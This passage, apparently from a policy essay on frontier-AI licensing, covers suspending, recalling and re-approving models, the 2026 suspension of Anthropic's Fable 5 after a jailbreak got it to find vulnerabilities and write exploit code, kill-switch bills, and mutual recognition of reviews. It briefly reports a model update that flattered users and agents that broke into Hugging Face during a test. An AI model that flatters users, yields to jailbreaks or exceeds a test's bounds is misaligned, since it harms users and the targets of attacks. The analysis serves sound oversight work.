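Critics can object that a consent rule makes weights harder to sell and therefore worth less. Suppose that the imagined model's developer is insolvent, that the best offer is $50 million from an unqualified buyer, and that the best qualified buyer offers $40 million. If the model loses 10% of its value each month and the regulator takes three months, the qualified buyer will pay only:

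40 × 0.9^3 ≈ $29 million

The creditors lose $21 million, slightly more from the delay than from having fewer buyers to choose from. A one-month review would cut the loss to $14 million. Part of the original $10 million difference may be money the unqualified buyer expected to save by neglecting security, and the public has no interest in protecting that part of the price.

Lenders would expect such losses and charge more, which would hurt a new developer that borrows against its model more than a rich one that pays for training from its profits. Under Section 184, the NRC can consent in advance to a mortgage on a reactor, and courts can then enforce the lender's rights subject to safety rules. A similar rule for AI could partly solve the problem by giving the lender a claim on the proceeds of a sale but no right to the weights.

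A harder objection to answer is that requiring consent for sales could concentrate the industry, because existing licence holders would qualify fastest and could buy failing rivals' models cheaply. The regulator could let cloud companies, universities and other potential buyers qualify before any sale, while a competition authority examined the effect on the market. The NRC reviewed more than 115 applications to transfer nuclear licences between 1999 and early 2020, which is some evidence that sales can continue under a consent rule. However, that count leaves out any buyers who gave up on a deal because of the rule, and a model, unlike a reactor, could become obsolete while its buyer waits for permission.

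## Suspending, recalling and re-evaluating approved models

Regulators approve a model based on a forecast or on tests of one version, and either can turn out to be wrong. The less they can foresee when they approve a model, the more important it is that they can reverse the decision. This power matters most when they grant a single approval before training, but they also need it when they test the finished model, because people keep finding new uses and weaknesses after release.

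### Five ways to take a model back

A suspension stops a service temporarily, usually while someone investigates. A restriction limits the service to some users. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. A recall requires everyone who holds a copy of the weights to return or delete it. A shutdown ends all use of the model, including by the developer's own staff.

| Remedy | Hosted model | Weights held by a partner | Published weights |
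|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Works within hours | Works if the partner obeys | Stops official downloads only |
| Restriction to some users | Works if the developer can tell users apart | Depends on the partner's checks | Affects new downloads only |
| Rollback | Works if the developer kept the older version ready | The partner has to install it | Users can keep the newer version |
| Recall of copies | Rarely needed | Possible, but deletion is hard to verify | Not feasible |
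| Shutdown | Works if the order also covers internal use | Every partner has to comply | Not feasible |

A hosted model is the easiest kind to withdraw, but the developer's options depend on what it has prepared beforehand. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users too much, which it could do because it still had the previous version. To restrict a model to vetted users, a developer must know who its users are.

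To recall a model from partners, the developer relies on contracts and inspections, and a partner that certifies deletion may still have a forgotten backup. If the weights are encrypted and the partner's machines need a new key from the developer every week, the developer can disable the partner's copy by withholding the key, unless someone has already extracted the unencrypted weights.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

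On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both hosted models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

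The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter with the Treasury secretary. Lau and colleagues recount that officials then asked Amodei to withdraw the models voluntarily, and that he refused because he considered the jailbreak too narrow to justify withdrawal.

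The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI czar David Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

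Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but it named the models, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. If the result is right, the suspension took very little away from attackers, who could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. Officials could not be sure of this on 12 June, when the method might still have led to something worse. That uncertainty could justify stopping the service for a few days of tests, but it is a weaker reason for a suspension of almost three weeks.

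The standard for ending the suspension changed during negotiations. White House officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

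By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company breaks its commitments. The public thus got back a slightly different product under new conditions, as it might after a second release approval, but the government and the company had settled the terms in private.

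### Whether an answer is an export

The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

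Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, examines the two provisions the department cited. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by listed countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

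Neither provision settles whether a customer who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's customers never see its weights or code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the same rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, even though a skilled engineer could work out the source code from it.

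Rozenshtein considers the government's theory at least plausible. He argues that weights are clearly technology, but that a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers and not its customers, since the weights stay on its servers. Dangerous answers might count as technology too, but that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, because existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

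Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its programmers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5 overnight. It argued that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact" (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The case therefore did not settle the legal question, and the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

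### What critics objected to

Some critics thought the government misunderstood what a weakness in a model means. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether officials will shut a model off each time one is found. The think tank CEPA complained that the order hurt people who were using the models to defend networks.

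Others accepted that a government might need to stop a model but disliked how this government did it. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the order's legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan objected that officials were deciding company by company who could use a new model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the department gave no public reasons for the order, which encouraged speculation that it had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

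Some people in Europe feared that Washington could now switch off AI services at will. Christakis rejects that reading in *The Anthropic episode* and thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, or a disproportionate response to one, though a hospital in Lyon would have lost access in either case.

The suspension was broader than intended, partly by accident. Officials wanted to exclude foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A release licence could require developers to build and test controls for separating groups of users in advance, so that a regulator could restrict access to a model instead of suspending it. However, checking nationality would be intrusive, and an attacker can borrow an American's account.

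### Powers written for the purpose

Under Article 93 of the European AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In the Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a product from new users, and "recall" means taking it back from existing users or disabling it. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

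The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any resulting commitments binding. This would have suited the Fable dispute, which also ended in commitments, though Lutnick could enforce those only by threatening another export order. Article 93 sets no deadline for the dialogue, so it looks less suited to an attack in progress. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026, and there is little, if any, record of their use by which to judge them.

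In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Developers would also have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

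TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes a covered incident as a loss of control, or unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million. That is a serious penalty for a system that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day.

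Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but their bill as introduced would not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems offered to third parties. The break-in began in a test, so it did not meet the first condition, and OpenAI's unreleased model did not meet the second.

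The bill's size thresholds create further gaps. The bill covers a system only if its computing cost over $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old on 12 June, so it would have met the revenue threshold only if officials treated earlier models as the same system. The imagined training run would cost about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour and fall outside the bill, but at $3 it would cost about $101 million and could be covered. Congress could apply the revenue threshold to the whole company and limit the testing exclusion to tests that stay inside their intended boundaries.

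Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that any such power would stop an intrusion in time. His objection is persuasive for fast attacks, since the Hugging Face break-in had ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, but it is weaker for dangers that build up over weeks. He also told Reason that developers might do no more for safety than the government required. The bill was still in committee in late November, when Lieu hoped to pass it by the end of the year. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the commerce secretary, and Anthropic's draft bill would give it to a federal judge.

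### How drug regulators reverse an approval

For decades, section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the US government to withdraw a drug's approval when new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective. The government must first offer the company a hearing, but if the drug poses an "imminent hazard", the health secretary can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

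Health secretaries have hardly ever used the emergency route. The standard example is phenformin, a diabetes drug, in 1977. The ordinary route can be very slow. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug for preventing premature births, after a follow-up trial found no benefit. The FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023, two and a half years later, which is longer than most frontier models stay in general use.

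An AI regulator needs scheduled tests as well as incident reports, because some harms are hard to trace to a model. Merck voluntarily withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Individual doctors had little chance of noticing this, because heart attacks are common anyway. Merck discovered it only because it was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. A model that helps fraudsters write better letters could also do harm that looks like ordinary crime, and no incident report would mention the model.

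A withdrawn drug can also return with restrictions. The makers of Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because some patients had developed a rare brain infection. Sales resumed in 2006, but only for patients and doctors enrolled in a monitoring programme. Mythos 5 similarly returned first to a small group of vetted organisations. The comparison works for hosted models. It works less well for models whose weights have been released, because copies of the weights don't run out as the tablets in patients' homes eventually do.

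### When to test a model again

A regulator can suspend a model sensibly only if someone notices that it has become more dangerous. Released models can be changed with little computing power. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. After they fine-tuned it for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, using 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model, it solved 15. When they made it reason for longer, by adding "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped, it solved 17.

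At $2 per chip-hour, that training cost about $14. No compute threshold would have flagged the change, although the test had only thirty problems and skill at mathematics is not dangerous in itself. Developers' own updates can also change a model's abilities substantially. DeepSeek updated its R1 model in May 2025, four months after releasing it. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70% to 87.5%, and that the average number of tokens it used per problem rose from 12,000 to 23,000.

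A licence could therefore require new tests when the developer lets the model reason for much longer than the evaluators did, for example ten times as long. Connecting the model to a new tool, such as a web browser or laboratory equipment, is also an easy trigger to define, since the developer knows when it happens. For fine-tuning, the regulator could rely on the tests that each altered copy must pass, and ask for a wider review when those copies repeatedly gain the same dangerous skill.

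A newly discovered weakness needs more judgment, as the Amazon report showed. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that scores jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools already allow;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

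The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, judging by Anthropic's own findings. The scale would give officials a score to cite when they act, and companies could dispute that score. But the firms drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to assess, or host them for customers, so a regulator should set the thresholds and have someone else do the scoring.

The 15-day reporting period in the AI Kill Switch Act would delay testing too long after an incident, at least when the model may still be causing harm. Requiring a short first notice within a day or two, with details to follow, would be more useful.

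A model can become riskier over time even if nobody changes it, because attackers keep learning. The six-month interval in METR's template may be too long for frontier models, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after twelve weeks. Full evaluations after every small update would overwhelm testers, so a regulator could accept short automated tests for most changes and require full evaluations only for larger ones.

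### Licences that expire

When a licence expires, the developer has to show that the model is still safe enough to have it renewed. A regulator with doubts can decline to renew, whereas revoking a permanent licence requires officials to find a reason and then defend it.

How long a licence should last depends on the cost of the renewals. Suppose that one model in ten becomes dangerous at some random point in a given year, that it then causes $100 million of harm a month, and that only a renewal review would catch it. The problem lasts for half the licence period on average. Annual renewals leave an expected harm of:

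0.1 × 6 months × $100 million = $60 million a year

Renewals every three months would reduce that to $15 million. The three extra reviews are worth having if they cost less than $45 million in total, including disruption to users. They would be worth less if they missed some problems.

If a regulator is slow to renew a licence, it could accidentally shut down a good service when the licence expires. It could let a hosted model keep running for a short time if the developer applied for renewal on time, since officials can still suspend the model. For published weights, an expiry date does little except stop the developer from offering downloads itself.

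Some researchers propose that the chips enforce the expiry date. In a 2024 proposal for "offline licensing", Petrie describes AI chips that stop working unless they hold an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The regulator signs each licence with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip checks the signature before it continues. Aguirre's metered chips apply the same idea. A regulator could halt a model without the operator's cooperation by refusing the next licence.

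Letting a chip's licence lapse would be a blunt way to withdraw one model, because a chip that counts operations or days can't identify what it is running. It would also stop the hospital records system on the same machines. To stop only one model, the chip would have to recognise the model's weights, and an owner might evade that by altering them slightly. A thief could also avoid the lock by using older chips that lack it, such as ordinary H100s. The imagined model takes up 500 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, so it would fit in the memory of seven or eight of them.

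### When users depend on the model

A withdrawal can probably do more harm than the June suspension did. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to the models they had used the week before. Even so, Legion called the harm to its business "existential", though no court tested that claim. A hospital that had spent a year building its patient records around one model would find it much harder to switch. National Law Review adds that a company may depend on a model without realising it, because software it bought automatically sends requests to the newest version.

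How much people depend on a model affects the decision to suspend it, as an invented example shows. Officials learn of a weakness and estimate a 10% chance that criminals could use it to do $100 million of damage a day, an expected loss of $10 million a day. They can suspend the whole service or block only requests related to hacking. Blocking those requests would prevent 90% of the damage.

| Net benefit per day, $ million | Soon after release | Once many users depend on it |
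|---|---|---|
| Suspend the service | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Block hacking requests | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 4 = 5 |

Suspension makes sense at first but later does more harm than good. The narrower remedy is worth using in both cases. The estimates also change as testers learn more. If testers lower the estimated chance from 10% to 2%, the expected damage falls to $2 million a day, and officials should end the suspension even if the model was released recently. An order should therefore set a date for reviewing the evidence.

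Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that Washington had blunt tools in June but no proportionate ones. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had already set out a range of proportionate measures for developers, borrowing from how companies respond to computer intrusions. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability or a connection to outside tools, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The advice covers only models whose developer still controls access.

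They also want developers to prepare in advance by making a team responsible for these steps and telling customers in their contracts to expect them. A regulator could also require customers whose failure would endanger people, such as hospitals, to keep an alternative model working and practise switching to it. The alternative should come from another supplier, because an older model from the same developer may share the flaw, as Opus 4.8 did, according to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report.

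Governments also come to depend on the models they have the power to suspend. Federal agencies and national laboratories were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June, five days before the public regained Fable 5. They had good reason to get it early, since they need to find flaws in their own systems. But an agency that relies on a model every day has a motive to play down the model's weaknesses, so officials whose work doesn't depend on it should decide whether to suspend or restore it.

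## National approval or mutual recognition after an international training review

The June 2026 export controls cut off users around the world whose governments had no say in the decision. One government's approval can also affect people abroad, because a model it clears for release can reach other countries within hours. Treaties limited to training leave each state to decide what its own people may use, but many states have few experts who could test a frontier model.

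Suppose an international body has approved a training run and tested the finished model. A country such as Kenya could then review the model itself before allowing its sale, or it could accept either the international body's finding or the release decision of the developer's home state. Accepting another body's approval instead of repeating the review is called mutual recognition.

### Certifying states instead of models

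*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for states to rely on one another's regulators. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states, not companies or models. It would check whether a state had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them.

In one version, a certified state would license AI companies, large data centres, and the development and deployment of models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP. The national regulator would examine the developer's plans before training, and would control access to the finished model, including fine-tuning and export of the weights. A small state could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but would impose any penalties itself.

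Trade restrictions would give states a reason to comply. Certified states could refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often fail to punish treaty violations because each hopes another will do it. Under this rule, a government that wanted to stop enforcing the restrictions would have to change its law and risk losing its certification. But if a major market left, others might follow.

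If the United States were certified, Kenya would know that American law covered the imagined model and that officials could enforce it, but not whether they had judged this model correctly. Kenya would still need a rule for admitting the model, because the certificate wouldn't show whether the model suits Kenya.

Trager and colleagues propose leaving inspection of leading developers to national regulators, partly because international inspectors could learn valuable training methods and pass them to rival states. An international body that tests finished models would have better evidence about each release than one that only certifies states, but it would also be a more attractive target for spies.

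The trade restrictions would work less well for AI than for physical goods, because it is hard to prove which model a foreign engineer used to design a car part. Trager and colleagues concede that export controls would have to change to deal with software.

### How one authority accepts another's aircraft

Aviation authorities rely on one another to review individual designs as well as to provide general oversight. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft type, and other authorities validate the certificate before the aircraft enters service in their countries. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) typically don't fully repeat each other's work, according to the industrial safety magazine ISHN.

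EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures* distinguish acceptance, streamlined validation and technical validation. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, explains the difference. Acceptance, which covers minor repairs for example, requires no application to the second authority. With streamlined validation, the second authority issues its own certificate based on the first authority's work. With technical validation, it examines the design itself, to a depth that depends on the risk. Each side keeps a list of safety topics that rule out the streamlined route, and the FAA added human factors to its list in 2022.

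Both authorities approved the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency's specialists had concentrated on the main novelties that others had highlighted, such as the engines and cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings triggered it on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

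The FAA had not understood MCAS well enough either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included experts from nine foreign authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had delegated many approvals to Boeing employees. The panel heard of undue pressure on some of them. It also found that some safety documents were not updated when MCAS changed during certification. In relying on the FAA, EASA was therefore also relying on Boeing.

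EASA validated the first MAX under the previous version of the recognition rules, so the later revision is not to blame for this. Aviation Today (2017) reported that the revision, made that year, would allow more approvals "without technical involvement" by the second authority.

### What Europe checked for itself

After the first crash, EASA adopted the FAA's emergency instructions on the day the FAA issued them. After the second, EASA suspended flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. China had ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft on 11 March.

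EASA then refused to delegate approval of Boeing's repairs to the FAA. It also insisted on reviewing other safety-critical systems that the US-EU agreement had left to the Americans, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019).

The review found problems beyond MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the tail surface that tilts the aircraft's nose up or down, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. Some of EASA's simulator results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also prohibited one kind of precision navigation because the results of its sensor-failure tests did not fully meet its safety objective.

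About 20 experts worked on the Boeing 737 Max for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). If they worked on nothing else, that is about 33 years of work for one person. EASA still relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure, according to its report, because the pandemic limited access to Boeing's simulator. However, EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had carried out its own tests and "did not rely on others", as AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports.

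Ky told the European Parliament in January 2021 that EASA had stopped reducing its involvement in American projects and would review them more independently, according to Air Freight News. The two sides kept validation, though, and the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists a version of the procedures that took effect in June 2025.

A state that validates an AI release could repeat EASA's original mistake by examining only the dangers that the developer and the first reviewer point out. It should receive the complete test record and a list of every change made since the tests. It should also run a few tests of its own choosing, because the developer and the first reviewer may both have missed a danger.

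### What medicines regulators share

The United States and the European Union recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. By July 2019 the FDA had assessed the inspection services of all EU member states and found them capable. Each side can now use the other's inspection reports for most human medicines, though it may still send its own inspectors. The agreement does not cover the decision to authorise a medicine.

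The FDA can also approve a drug based only on foreign trials if the results apply to American patients and medical practice, the researchers are competent, and the FDA can check the data, by inspection if necessary. The company then does not have to repeat the trials in the United States, but the FDA can still refuse the drug.

Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has had a faster procedure for products that certain foreign regulators have already approved. The regulator still makes its own decision but relies heavily on the foreign assessment. Kenya could treat an international AI review the same way, doing a short national check instead of a full evaluation.

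### Which findings could travel

The international body could share its test results on the hypothetical model, as medicines regulators share inspection reports. A model's knowledge of virology is the same in every country, but the answers to other questions depend on where people use the model.

| Question about the model | Could a state rely on the international review? | What remains for the state |
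|---|---|---|
| Can it help someone build a biological weapon? | Largely, if the version is the same | How much risk to accept |
| Do its safeguards work? | Partly | Tests in local languages and with local users |
| May it give medical or legal advice? | No | Local law and professional rules |
| May hospitals or power companies depend on it? | No | Whether they have a substitute if the service stops |
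| Which political content may it produce? | No | Free speech and election law |

Language testing belongs partly to national review and partly to international review. Kenyan testers may be best placed to find a request in Swahili that gets around the model's safeguards, but a criminal in Canada could use the same request. Kenya should therefore send such a finding back to the international body so that every state can reconsider its approval.

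Countries still have to interpret shared capability results, and they can reach different decisions. If testers find that the model gives slight help with hacking, a country with well-defended hospitals might accept the risk and another might not.

### What national institutes have done together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and ran its first joint test that month.

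A second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a third, in July, which tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Britain, Singapore and Japan led both exercises. UK AISI names nine participants in the third, and the United States is not among them, although most of the leading developers are American.

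These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to clear models for release. The network has kept the same focus since then. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests. The American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said the consensus reflected much of its own work and that it would keep advocating for US interests, according to NIST (2026). In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which gives guidance on choosing and running such tests.

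No state appears to have agreed to accept another member's test results in place of its own review when deciding on a release. Most members have no release approval process in which to use them. Mutual recognition would still require common testing methods, because a regulator can't interpret a foreign score without knowing how hard the testers tried to get a dangerous answer.

### Repeated reviews and repeated mistakes

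Supporters of mutual recognition can point to the cost of repeating reviews. Suppose a full review costs $2 million and 50 countries each require one. The reviews would cost $100 million, compared with about $67 million for the computing in the hypothetical training run. A developer that expected to earn $500,000 from a small country would probably not pay $2 million to enter it. The country could waive its review, but it would then be relying on others' judgment with no formal right to see the evidence.

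Separate reviews can also serve as trade barriers. A government might fail a foreign model to protect a local company and claim safety as the reason. Trager and colleagues note that the international certification system for electrical equipment forbids duplicate testing, partly to keep countries from politicising the process.

The case against recognition is that one mistake can spread to every state that relies on the first review. Suppose that a review misses 20% of dangerous models. A second, fully independent review would reduce the share that passes both to 4%. But reviewers who use the same methods will often miss the same things. If half the misses come from a blind spot that both reviewers share, the share that gets through is:

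0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 11%

The network's common methods make foreign results easier to trust but a second review less useful. States could share a core set of tests and ask a few institutes to look for dangers using their own methods.

Open-weight release changes the calculation, because a single approval is enough to make the model available everywhere. Suppose that a developer could publish from any of ten states, and that each state's independent review catches 80% of dangerous models. The chance that at least one state approves a dangerous model is:

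1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

One shared review would let through only 20%. For published weights, a refusal by the international body should therefore bind every member. For a hosted service, each state could still refuse a model that the body had cleared, since the developer can block customers in one country and serve those in another.

Recognising the home state's decision also carries a risk of political favour, since a government may be lenient with a developer that supplies its army. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 analysis from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that President Trump and other American officials have favoured taking government stakes in AI companies. A government that owned part of a developer would profit from its own approval. Other states would have good reason to prefer an international finding, provided that the same government couldn't also control the international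 body.

### Approval does not guarantee access

RUSI is more worried about who gets access. It contrasts the classified threshold in the June executive order with the European Union's power to evaluate models, which is based on a published law. It also argues that "trusted partner", the order's term for others who get early access, can be a political label presented as a technical one, because outsiders can't see what a partner must do to qualify.

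Mutual recognition would not guarantee access to a model in other countries. Kenya could accept the international body's finding that a model is safe, and the United States could still forbid the developer to serve Kenyans. Kenyan banks would then have to defend themselves without a tool that American banks could use to find flaws in their software. Early access for a few partners can be justified while developers repair dangerous flaws, but it is harder to justify if nobody publishes the criteria for access or says when the restriction will end.

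RUSI expects countries that fear exclusion to build their own models or rely more on open weights. It cites Latin America's Latam-GPT and a Singaporean national programme that builds on Alibaba's Qwen. That could weaken an international licensing system, because a country that depends on open weights has less reason to support limits on publishing them.

RUSI wants governments and developers to agree on shared terms for levels of access and to publish what triggers a review and how a partner qualifies. It admits that standards bodies may move too slowly and suggests starting with minimum disclosures. A training treaty could also require a member that withholds an approved service from another member to give a reason that the international body can examine. The United States would probably resist such a clause, but without one, other states would accept limits on their own developers with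 no assurance that they could use the models those limits allow.
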